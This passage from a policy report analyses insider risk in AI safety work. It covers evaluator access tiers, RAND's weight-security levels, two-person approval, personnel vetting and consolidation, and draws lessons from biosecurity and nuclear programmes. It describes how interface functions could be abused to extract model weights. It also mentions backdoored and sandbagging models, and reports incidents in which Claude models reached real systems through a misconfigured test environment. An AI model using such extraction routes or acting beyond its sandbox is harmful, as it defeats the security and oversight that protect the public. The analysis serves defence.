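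Level 2 adds grey-box access, which lets testers retrain the model on their own examples and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. A tester who sees only its answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the right one at least once, while a tester who sees the probabilities can read the 1% from a single attempt. But a skilled person can use those probabilities to work out parts of the model's design. The testers' work also becomes hazardous, since a thief could use a set of examples that removes a model's safeguards.

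At Level 3, testers have white-box access, so they can alter the model's internal activity, retrain it towards any goal they choose, and study the filters separately. This gives them the best chance of finding a backdoor or catching a model that deliberately does badly on tests. It might also let them reconstruct some of the weights. Testers also receive information that would help someone plan an attack, including the developer's collection of hostile prompts, the thresholds at which its filters act, and its rules on what employees can access.

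Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now and would keep Level 3 mainly for large jumps in ability. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The evidence that white-box testing finds more comes from open-weight models, so it is still a reasonable guess that it would help with a leading closed model.

### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

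Testers can use some grey-box and white-box methods through an interface, a program that passes their requests to the model and returns the results while the weights stay on the developer's servers. How safe this is depends on which requests the interface accepts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time. Anyone who calls it enough times can collect every weight. An engineer could also extract the weights by running the model with their own choice of loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training). Level 3 testers would have something close to that ability.

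RAND suggested several ways to close this gap. A developer can offer only functions that its security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as sending text to the model and getting text back. It can let researchers run any code on the server but cap how much data leaves. Or it can put the model on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

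RAND's example of a cap was one gigabyte per researcher per month. If a 1,000-gigabyte model could be shrunk to a quarter of that size by storing each weight less precisely, one researcher who spent the whole quota on theft would need almost 21 years to copy it. A hundred working together would need two and a half months.

With a cap on the total, adding researchers doesn't speed up a theft. RAND gave the example of letting out less than 1% of the weights' size in a year. For this model, 1% is ten gigabytes, which would give a hundred researchers only 100 megabytes each for a year's work. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought they would prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought they would be quite inconvenient and still fail to prevent it.

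On-site testing allows deeper access because the evaluator works in the developer's building. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, such as escorts, reading rooms for sensitive documents and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. RAND thought an isolated room was promising for the most flexible kinds of research but expensive and hard to scale up. Hosting ten times as many testers would require many more rooms and escorts.

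If an account expires on the last day of a test, a password stolen a month later is useless. A log of who opened which file can identify a thief, as Google's old records did with Linwei Ding, but it doesn't stop the theft. Controls like these failed at a contractor in the April 2026 Mythos access.

A developer can also divide sensitive material so that nobody outside sees all of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows it to send different sections of a risk report to different outside reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one reviewer. Inside the company, Anthropic used to promise the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the report to at least 200 employees, a change it attributed partly to the company's growth. Anthropic is therefore already limiting access as its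 staff grows, as supporters of access limits recommend. But this also means fewer people can notice when the public version leaves out something important.

Access limits do not control what the model itself does. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured another organisation's test environment and left it connected to the internet. The problem was not access to the weights. An interface limits what a tester can copy, but an AI agent can still act through whatever computer the tester connects it to. Each new testing organisation therefore adds another chance for someone to make the same mistake.

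### What a second person adds

If copying the weights needs a colleague's approval, a theft can succeed only if two people go wrong. With 100 people and the illustrative p of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that at least one goes wrong in a given year is about 1%, or once in 100 years. A hundred people make 4,950 possible pairs. If they act independently, the chance that both members of a given pair go wrong in the same year is 1 in 100 million, so the chance that this happens in at least one pair is about 0.005%, or once in 20,000 years.

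The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so the approval rule protects a large group less well than a small one. Dividing staff into closed teams, whose members can approve only each other's requests, removes most of the extra pairs.

| People with access | Chance that at least one goes wrong in a year | Chance that two who could approve each other both do |
|---|---|---|
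| 100 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 in one group | 9.5% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 in ten closed teams of 100 | 9.5% | 0.05% |

These figures assume that people act independently, which is a poor assumption for people who work together, because a thief who needs a partner will look for one. If one in ten wrongdoers among the 100 people found a partner, the yearly chance of a successful pair would be 0.1%, which is 20 times the figure under independence. One in ten is about the share of conspiracies in the database that Bunn and Sagan cite. A loyal colleague who approves one request in ten without reading it creates the same risk.

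Shared beliefs are worse, because they can lead many people to leak at once. Suppose nobody in the group would leak in an ordinary year, but one year in a hundred brings a bitter dispute, perhaps over a model that many of the staff think the company is hiding from the public. In that year, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding to leak. Each person's average yearly chance, p, is still 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one person leaks in a given year falls to 0.6%, but the chance that two or more do rises to 0.26%, about 50 times what it would be if they decided independently. Safety researchers may be especially prone to this, since many chose their work because of similar convictions about AI.

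The rule is still worth having, because even 0.26% is well below 1% and the second person also catches honest mistakes. The rule works better when the approver comes from another team and has no personal tie to the person asking. RAND wanted a security specialist to review sensitive actions for a similar reason, and it wanted a senior executive among those who approve each new copy of the weights.

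### RAND's limits on who can reach the weights

RAND based its 2024 recommendations on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It described five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could expect to stop. Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. Level 3 is the first that should stop a disgruntled employee, and it should also stop organised cybercriminals. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states even when they try their hardest, and RAND thought no company could yet reach it.

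Reducing the number of people with authorised access is central to RAND's Level 3. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a cap on output. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. Nobody would have permanent access, and outside services would have none at all. If the 20 needed each other's approval and acted independently, the chance of two going wrong in the same year would be about 1 in 500,000 at the illustrative p.

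These numbers cap how many people can access the weights, but not how many can query the model. A developer could employ thousands of safety researchers and still stay within them, which is the best evidence that research can be separated from the most serious kind of leak. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell much further, to "the low tens". Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND itself said better interfaces would ease the conflict, because people who can do their work through an interface don't need direct access to the weights.

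Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this developers have adopted. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. If the estimate is right, most have only begun on the level that covers insiders. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026 by reducing standing access to weights, but without a number nobody can compare the reduction with RAND's limits.

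Some of the technology is also unfinished. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it, should be the next step. Two years later, the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it as the field's fourth most important task. Similar hardware could let an outsider run deep tests without seeing the weights, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become faster and easier to use before developers can rely on them.

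### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

A developer can adopt strict controls and still exclude some insiders from the threats it promises to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its ASL-3 protections. RAND's Level 3 has a similar name but treats insiders differently. Anthropic's standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, as well as any insider a state had compromised. It counted people as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the model weights. The standard still covered employees who would have to break in to reach the weights.

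Anthropic explained that the danger at that stage came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument is fair for a thief who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. It is weaker for one who posts them online, as happened with LLaMA, because anyone can then use an unguarded model that the developer can't repair.

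The version in force since July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, includes a recommendation for the whole industry on AI that could automate research or dramatically speed it up. It recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. The company itself plans to keep detailed records of its AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour, including by staff.

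Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, but its policy no longer lists exactly which attackers those protections must stop. The protections presumably still don't have to stop the attackers excluded in 2025. Anthropic has therefore promised least about the people who each add the most risk, although its actual security may be better than its promises.

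### What the limits cost

Restrictions slow research down. RAND acknowledged that a security review of each sensitive action could cause significant delays. An evaluator who has 20 working days and waits two days for approval of each new experiment can run at most ten in sequence. A shorter test may leave time only for standard questions. Developers also have to build the interface, supervise visitors and answer requests, often just before a release.

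Access limits make some studies impossible. RAND noted that popular software for inspecting a model's internals would break all of RAND's proposed interface rules, because the software needs full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools, work in an isolated room or study open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access often can't replace another. For instance, a complete description of the training data won't make up for being unable to look inside a model that may have a backdoor.

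Limits on information can also leave evaluators unable to check what the developer tells them. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is useful, but it doesn't let an outsider judge whether the internal tests were any good. A company can also cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by asking outside reviewers who have seen the unredacted text to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. For now, the policy requires such a review only for Anthropic's most capable models and heavily redacted reports, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

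### What access limits cannot protect

Access limits work best for model weights because the files are so large. In RAND's example, a researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, which is enough for well over 100 million words. A cap strict enough to stop the theft of a model would therefore not stop someone from stealing a jailbreak or a finished laboratory protocol.

Such a cap doesn't protect test data either. An interface can even expose an evaluator's secret questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers. People take their know-how with them when they leave, although RAND thinks practical steps can reduce that risk substantially. Access rules don't help with models and datasets that researchers have already published.

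For these artifacts, it may be more useful to reduce the number of people who need access. Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who attack them for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with reward programmes it had run on its biological filters since April. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and an automated system may miss tricks that an outsider would think of. But if the result holds up, a developer can do more red-teaming without more people learning which jailbreaks work, though it then has to guard a single system that can produce more working jailbreaks than any one red-teamer knows.

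## Can screening and monitoring staff catch a dangerous insider?

A cap on downloads can stop a researcher from taking a model's weights, but not from remembering a jailbreak. To protect anything small enough to memorise, a developer has to choose trustworthy people and notice if one of them becomes less trustworthy. The US military has tried to do both since the Cold War through personnel reliability programmes, first for people who handle nuclear weapons and later for those who work with chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens.

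### How a reliability programme works

Anyone whose job would give them access first goes through a background investigation. In the military's biological programme, investigators search federal and local records and check the person's credit, and they repeat these checks every five years. A doctor reviews the person's medical and psychological history for anything that could impair judgement, such as heavy drinking. A certifying official, usually the person's commander or a delegate, then uses the results to decide whether to grant access.

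After that, supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, colleagues report concerns, and participants must report changes in their own lives, such as an arrest or a new prescription. If a report raises doubts, the official can suspend the person's access, and later restore it or withdraw it for good. Under the military's rules, removal is not a punishment. Someone taking strong painkillers after an operation, for example, might lose access for a few weeks.

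Civilian scientists who work with select agents face a much lighter check, called a security risk assessment. The FBI searches databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, set out in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). The list covers fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people convicted of, or facing charges for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also covers most citizens of countries that support terrorism, and anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. In 2009 the assessment did not include a drug test or a review of the applicant's finances, and an approval lasted five years.

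A history of mental illness disqualifies people only if a court has declared them mentally unfit or they have been committed to an institution. People who seek treatment voluntarily, even in a hospital, can still get access. No database would have contained Ivins's remark to a coworker about "paranoid, delusional thoughts". A reliability programme at least gives the coworker an official to tell, but it works only if the coworker speaks up and the official acts.

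### What the reviews of 2009 found

After the FBI named Ivins in August 2008, several official bodies considered whether civilian laboratories needed a system closer to the military's. They had little evidence. GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated the cost, effectiveness or impact of the reliability programmes that agencies had set up since 2001.

Attacks are so rare that it is almost impossible to test directly whether a programme prevents them. At GAO's historical rate of one suspected attacker in about 60 years, a programme that did nothing would still have about an 85% chance of going ten years without an attack. GAO suggested stress tests against a range of scenarios instead. For example, an inspector could submit an application that hides a disqualifying fact, or check how often supervisors report what they are supposed to.

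The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability programme. Its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) concludes that the burden on laboratories was not justified, because there was "insufficient evidence" that such measures reduce the danger from insiders. Like Palese, the board feared strict rules would drive scientists out of the field, and perhaps push the work into countries with weaker rules. It also thought the rules could isolate the remaining researchers from other scientists, which might make an insider attack more likely.

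The board preferred to strengthen the FBI's check and to build a culture in which scientists feel responsible for security. Many of the people it consulted called such a culture the best defence against insiders. But this was opinion, and the board had no more proof that culture works than it had for reliability programmes. Its better argument was that a laboratory can improve its culture without spending much or disrupting research.

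The reviewers also disagreed about why the FBI's check had led to only 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. The NSABB thought the low rate showed that laboratories were already doing an "extremely effective job" of screening people before they applied. The National Research Council pointed out that the check might instead be too lenient and let dangerous people through. The rejection rate could not show which explanation was right, because nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied.

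A federal working group co-chaired by the defence and health departments wanted more monitoring than the NSABB did. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report of the Working Group* (2009) recommends requiring laboratories to hold supervisors accountable and to have staff report on themselves and their peers. The National Research Council found too little information to say that drug testing would significantly reduce the danger, but thought the government might consider it for people who work with the worst pathogens. In a later report, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the NSABB said that someone should assess the effectiveness and side effects of whatever measures laboratories adopt.

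Some of the NSABB's objections apply less to AI companies than to biology. The board argued that the nuclear model suits materials that exist only in guarded places and research that was secret from the start. Most select agents occur in nature, and universities study them openly. The weights of an unreleased model exist only on guarded computers, and the people who work on them already expect secrecy, so a leading AI company is more like a weapons laboratory than a university. A reliability programme would burden a university group that studies small, public models and would protect almost nothing.

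### One offender among 10,000

Dangerous people are so rare that even a very good test mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose that 10,000 people have access, one of them will commit a serious offence, and a test flags 90% of offenders and 5% of everyone else. The test will wrongly flag about 500 innocent people. Without other evidence, the chance that a flagged person is the offender is about 1 in 557.

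The National Research Council gives a similar example for lie detectors, with 10,000 government employees including ten spies. If examiners set the test to catch about 80% of the spies, it flags eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to flag only about 40 loyal employees, it catches just two spies. Catching more spies with the test means flagging more loyal employees.

The last column of the table shows how much growth in a research field each test could offset. If flagged people never get access, a test that catches a share s of offenders cuts the expected number of failures from N × p to N × p × (1 − s). The field could then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) before the expected number of failures returned to its old level.

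| Test | Share of offenders caught | Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged for each offender caught | Growth it could offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative test | 90% | 5% | 556 | Tenfold |
| Lie detector, strict setting | 80% | 16% | 200 | Fivefold |
| Lie detector, lenient setting | 20% | 0.4% | 20 | 25% |

False alarms therefore don't make a test useless. An employer with many good applicants for each job might turn away 5% of them to cut the danger by 90%. But the National Research Council says that no test of this kind is accurate enough, and good candidates for specialised research are scarce. The lenient lie detector raises few false alarms, but its benefit would be cancelled if the group grew by a quarter. A field that tripled in size would need a test that catches two thirds of offenders to offset its growth.

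Employers can also investigate further before they reject anyone. If they ran a second, equally accurate and fully independent check on the 501 or so people the first test flagged, about 25 innocent people would still be flagged, and the chance of catching the offender would fall to 81%. A third such check would leave about one innocent person flagged and lower the chance to 73%. But real checks are not independent. A researcher with large debts and relatives abroad may look suspicious to a lie detector examiner, a credit agency and an interviewer, while a careful spy may look harmless to all three.

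An employer can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a conversation or a few weeks without access to the model weights, but even a few are serious if they end careers.

### Deterrence and warnings nobody acted on

Screening may also deter people from applying if they expect investigators to look into their bank records and foreign contacts. Nobody counts these people, so figures for rejected applicants understate what screening achieves. Delaney and colleagues accept strong deterrence and thorough vetting as evidence that a company has the danger under control. They add that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the danger, because foreign agents are so difficult to catch. A government can choose an agent with a clean record.

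Screening also deters honest people who dislike intrusive questions. The National Research Council mentions a worry that applicants who find screening unfair may come to resent their employer, though it found no clear evidence that this affects their later behavior. Complacency is a better-founded concern. An employer that introduces an honesty test may decide it no longer needs its security cameras, and theft may then rise. Sagan feared the same overcompensation from adding guards.

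Continued monitoring has an easier task than a one-off test because it only has to detect something that has already begun, not predict what somebody will do years later. The National Research Council observes that people in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed a screening. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of rules for protecting AI models against the most capable states, reproduces guidance from the US standards agency NIST on what to look for. NIST says there is "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes follow a period of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with coworkers.

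But somebody has to act on the signs, and Bunn and Sagan's guide to insider threats warns organisations not to assume that anyone will. Fort Hood is one of its main examples. An instructor and a colleague had each called Nidal Hasan a "ticking time bomb", yet his official evaluations were favourable. The military's biological programme certified Ivins in the same month that his institute barred him from its high-containment laboratories. In both cases, the organisation had information it should have acted on, so better initial screening would not have fixed the problem.

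Such cases also make monitoring look easier than it is, because we know how they ended. Many people quarrel with colleagues or go through a bad year and never harm anyone. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 people every month and clears 99.9% of the innocent ones. The review would still raise about ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year, and after that many, investigators may not look closely at the next one.

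Colleagues also have reasons to keep quiet. They may like the person, doubt their own judgement or fear that a report will get the person fired. A manager may not want to lose a specialist who is hard to replace. The military's rule that removal is not a punishment helps, because people are more willing to report a friend, or their own drinking, if the likely result is a temporary change of duties.

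### What AI companies would add

Gekker and colleagues want governments to help AI companies adapt the checks used for defence and intelligence staff. Ordinary commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and previous jobs. A government investigation also looks at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, social media and patterns of mental health treatment. Lying to the investigators can be a crime. Companies could put staff through the existing security clearance system, or the government could run selected checks, such as searching for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance.

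The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked this proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it among the ten most important tasks. That seems about right. Better checks should work well against some threats, such as the North Korean operatives who have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Investigators can verify that applicants are who they claim to be, but they can only predict whether a genuine applicant will later become disloyal.

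The draft SL5 standard shows what a full system might look like. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and people who know them. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level adds notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, much more often than the five-year cycle for people with access to select agents.

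Such rules might have helped in some of the known cases. A check before hiring could not have found Linwei Ding's thefts, because they began when Ding was already working at Google. Ding would probably have lied on a form about second jobs, but a yearly search of public records could have found the start-up in China sooner. A rule on foreign contacts would have covered Alfozan's alleged dealings with a member of the Saudi royal family, if Alfozan had obeyed it. In DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, researchers concluded from the recorder that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access, which would help even if vetting failed.

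The SL5 draft says private vetting is "inherently limited" because a company can search only sources legally open to it. It leaves open whether a company could ever vet staff well enough to counter a foreign government without official help. The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, partly in case vetting misses someone.

Full vetting would also be impractical for many of the people safety work brings in. A biologist who uses a model in a 16-hour trial is unlikely to agree to an investigation that takes longer than the trial. A check that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people would flag about 2,500 of the 50,000 contractors who worked on Anthropic's models. It makes more sense to limit what these people can access and save detailed investigations for the few who can copy weights.

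Under a scheme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, the US government now vets its staff continuously rather than periodically. This would catch an arrest or sudden debt sooner. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes extending continuous vetting and similar measures to AI models that do the work of cleared staff.

### Foreign researchers

Anthropic suspended Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because an export-control directive required a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so even its own foreign employees lost access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the government lifted the rule after less than three weeks. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from leading models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

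A nationality ban would drastically shrink the pool of researchers. According to figures cited by Just Security, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The ban would exclude a smaller share than that, because some of them were American citizens who had studied elsewhere and others had since become citizens. But it would still exclude a large number of people, many of whom could take their skills to a rival country.

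Just Security recommends matching the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for biological, chemical or cyber dangers would answer questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest review and continuous vetting. Many safety researchers would therefore face closer vetting than most of their colleagues.

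US arms export rules already take a similar approach to some transfers. They look for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, rather than excluding people for their nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban, but it may flag many of the same people because the rules also count continuing contact with citizens of those countries. A Chinese researcher who phones and visits family at home would have plenty of such contact.

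Under some stricter export rules, a model's answer about a weapon can count as restricted technical data, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing such data with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees out of certain weapons tests. Fewer insiders would then have access to the most hazardous evaluations, but the restriction might also exclude the person best able to spot a fault.

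### Privacy, employment law and appeals

Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where state law limits secret investigations of staff. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected agent should not get to read the assessment.

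Government agencies could help companies get around this by assisting with vetting, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists among the things agencies may do for AI companies. Under Just Security's version, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of sensitive jobs.

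Secret recommendations would protect intelligence sources but make mistakes harder to correct. Of the 192 people who failed the select-agent check, 58 appealed and 22 of those won, even though the check relied on definite facts such as criminal convictions. Judgements about foreign influence are much less definite, and an employee who can't learn the reason for a refusal has little chance of showing that it was wrong.

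### When dissent looks like disloyalty

Police and bank records won't show who might publish a jailbreak because they believe it is right. To find such people, a company would have to ask about their beliefs, for instance whether they would ever break a confidentiality agreement to warn the public. Such a loyalty test works badly, because a thoughtful applicant might say that it depends on the danger, while a spy would say no. The company would reject candid people and learn nothing about the rest.

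Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a critic can look like a threat. NIST's warning signs include disgruntlement and conflict with coworkers, and under the SL5 draft, a company would suspend access when signs of risk appear. A safety researcher who keeps telling managers that a model isn't ready for release may show both signs while doing the job well. Contact with outsiders is another common warning sign, but it is part of the job for anyone working with METR. OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers say the company punished them for this kind of work, which OpenAI denies.

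Silencing such people would hide faults from the company and make the monitoring less effective. Some military laboratory scientists and academics told GAO that intrusive reliability programmes hurt morale by making it official that "no one can be trusted". People who feel that way are less likely to report a colleague's strange behaviour or admit that they are in trouble themselves.

The military's principle that removal is not a punishment protects an AI researcher less than it seems to. If a company suspends someone's access a week before they finish a critical report on a model, the report may never appear, even if the company does not call the suspension a punishment. The person who decides on suspensions should therefore not answer to the managers whose product the researcher is criticizing. The researcher should also get written reasons, a quick appeal, and a way to reach the board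 or a regulator without the security team monitoring the contact.

Rules about conduct carry less of this danger than rules about attitude. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report security violations by employees and contractors, whether or not anyone meant harm. An unapproved download counts equally against a critic and a loyal employee, and it can be investigated without asking what either thinks of the company.

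## Would fewer sites and fewer people be safer?

Consolidation, a third remedy alongside access limits and screening, means moving dangerous material and work into fewer sites with fewer authorised people, as Ebright wanted for biodefence. The US government has done this with some of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in its nuclear weapons laboratories, so we know roughly how long it took, what it cost and what went wrong.

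### Clearing the Livermore laboratory

In 2007 the Department of Energy stored Category I material, the kinds and amounts of plutonium and uranium that need the strictest protection, at ten sites in eight states. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) describes a proposal to halve the number of sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in the densely populated San Francisco Bay area, was one of the sites due to lose its material. The department expected to spend $464 million to store and guard Livermore's material between 2007 and 2014.

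Bunn and Harrell (2012), in *Consolidation*, point out that removing nuclear material from a building eliminates the chance of theft there, while better guarding can only reduce it. Every site also has its own insiders who might steal material. But Plaue (2012), in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012*, attributes the Livermore removal mainly to a wish to save money on security.

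Moving the material out of Livermore took five years. According to Riley (2013), in *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, the lab had about 1,700 items to move, and staff had to process nearly all of them before shipping. Preparing a single package of plutonium oxide took about two months. Most of the material went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the rest to several other sites. The last of it left in September 2012, two years before the original deadline.

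Livermore estimated the cost at $41.3 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009). It also expected to pay about $15.2 million in bonuses to guards who stayed until the end. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories, had predicted savings of about $30 million a year, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012). At that rate, the savings would cover both sums in less than two years.

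Other sites also had costs. In 2020 the federal government agreed to pay South Carolina $600 million to settle a dispute over 9.5 tonnes of plutonium it had moved to Savannah River in the early 2000s, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Wilson Announces Largest Single Legal Settlement in South Carolina History* (2020). It must still remove the plutonium by 2037. Savannah River had planned to store standard containers, but about a fifth of the plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, was in 12-foot fuel rods. *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials* puts the extra cost of continued storage at Hanford at about $85 million a year.

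Livermore was also less secure while it waited for the removal. Because the material was leaving, NNSA cancelled security upgrades and let the laboratory prepare for a weaker attack than most other sites had to. Some highly experienced employees left. In April 2008 inspectors staged a mock terrorist attack and gave the guard force the lowest rating. Officials also blamed poor training and a change of contractor, so the planned removal was only part of the cause. An AI company could have the same problem if it told a research team that the team would soon be closed, because people with sensitive access would have less reason to be careful and might hold a grievance.

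Livermore's scientists continued to use the material after it was moved. The laboratory trained staff to do the same work at Los Alamos, in Nevada and in Idaho. Clearing a site therefore removes a place to steal from, but the site's scientists may still be insiders.

In May 2026 the government partly reversed the decision. NNSA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) allows larger amounts of plutonium back into Livermore, though not Category I amounts. The laboratory will add about 245 staff, and plutonium shipments will rise from 22 to 40 a year. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group, objects in *Momentous Change Enables More Plutonium at Livermore Lab* that NNSA held no public hearing on the draft plan. NNSA made the change because it doesn't have enough capacity for plutonium research, which suggests that consolidation lasts only as long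 as the remaining sites can do all the work.

### Why nobody did the same for biology

In 2009, GAO proposed a single body to oversee high-containment laboratories, whose work would include determining how many the country needed. White House security staff disagreed with the proposal in 2012, and GAO lists it as closed and not implemented. The Congressional Research Service had mentioned a stronger option, in which Congress would order a national assessment of needs and perhaps ban new construction until it was finished.

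A 2010 presidential order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, instead told officials to identify the most dangerous select agents for special attention and to consider shortening the list of select agents. A shorter list would reduce the number of registered laboratories even if every sample stayed where it was. According to ASPR's *FESAP Best Practices Checklist*, White House staff asked an expert panel in September 2014, after a series of incidents, how to determine the right number of laboratories. GAO had wanted an answer to the same question five years earlier.

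The number of organisations registered to hold select agents has fallen since then. But the average number of approved people at each rose from 35 in 2016 to 39 in 2024, so approved people have become slightly more concentrated.

Ownership probably explains much of the difference between the nuclear and biological cases. One department owned all ten nuclear sites and paid for their guards, and Congress had set a target date. The biology laboratories belong to many separate universities, companies and government agencies, none of which would save money by closing another's laboratory. AI is closer to biology in this respect. Bunn and Harrell suggest creating a financial incentive by setting security rules so strict that holding dangerous material becomes expensive. If everyone who held a secret model's weights had to meet RAND's higher security levels, most small groups would choose to work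 through the developer's servers.

### Three ways to consolidate AI safety work

Several developers could share a secure test centre, where outside researchers would do the most hazardous work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say strong protection for AI know-how would involve isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. They think some of this might be impossible without government help. Sharing a centre makes sense because few testing organisations could afford such a building alone.

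But a developer that sends weights to a test centre keeps its own copy, because it still needs to run the model, whereas Livermore had no plutonium left to lose once it had shipped it. If ten developers each have 20 people who can copy their weights, a new centre with 30 people who can copy all ten models raises the number of people who could steal a model from 200 to 230. The centre would reduce the danger only if it replaced other copies, or if its staff tested the models over a connection and never held the weights.

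Governments could run the evaluations instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models with reduced safeguards, and a proposal in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Government testing would concentrate the work in fewer organisations if government testers replaced private ones, but it would increase the number of insiders if both groups worked alongside each other.

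The last option is to confine hazardous studies to the developers' own staff. Anthropic did this for a time in the summer of 2026, when it paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. This option gives the fewest people access, since the developer's staff need it anyway, but it leaves the developer to judge its own product.

### How much can each person reach?

Suppose 1,000 people work at ten sites, and consolidation leaves 300 people at one. At the illustrative p of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one failure in a given year falls from 9.5% to 3.0%. The expected rate falls from one failure every ten years to one every 33.

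If the new site holds everything that was spread over ten sites, each insider may be able to reach ten times as much. If harm rises in proportion, each failure is ten times as bad, and the expected loss triples even though failures are rarer.

The earlier formula for expected harm, N × p × H, gives the break-even point. If 1 marks the values before the change and 2 the values afterwards, consolidation lowers the expected loss when

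N₂ × p₂ × H₂ < N₁ × p₁ × H₁

or, rearranged,

H₂/H₁ < (N₁/N₂) × (p₁/p₂)

In the example, N₁/N₂ is 1,000/300, or about 3.3. If p stays the same, consolidation lowers the expected loss only if the average failure does less than 3.3 times as much harm as before. Better vetting and guarding at the single site would raise that limit by lowering p. If p fell to a third of its old value, the limit would rise to ten times as much harm.

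| Harm per failure after consolidation | Expected loss if p stays the same | Expected loss if p falls to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 70% lower | 90% lower |
| 3.3 times as high | Unchanged | 67% lower |
| Ten times as high | Three times as high | Unchanged |

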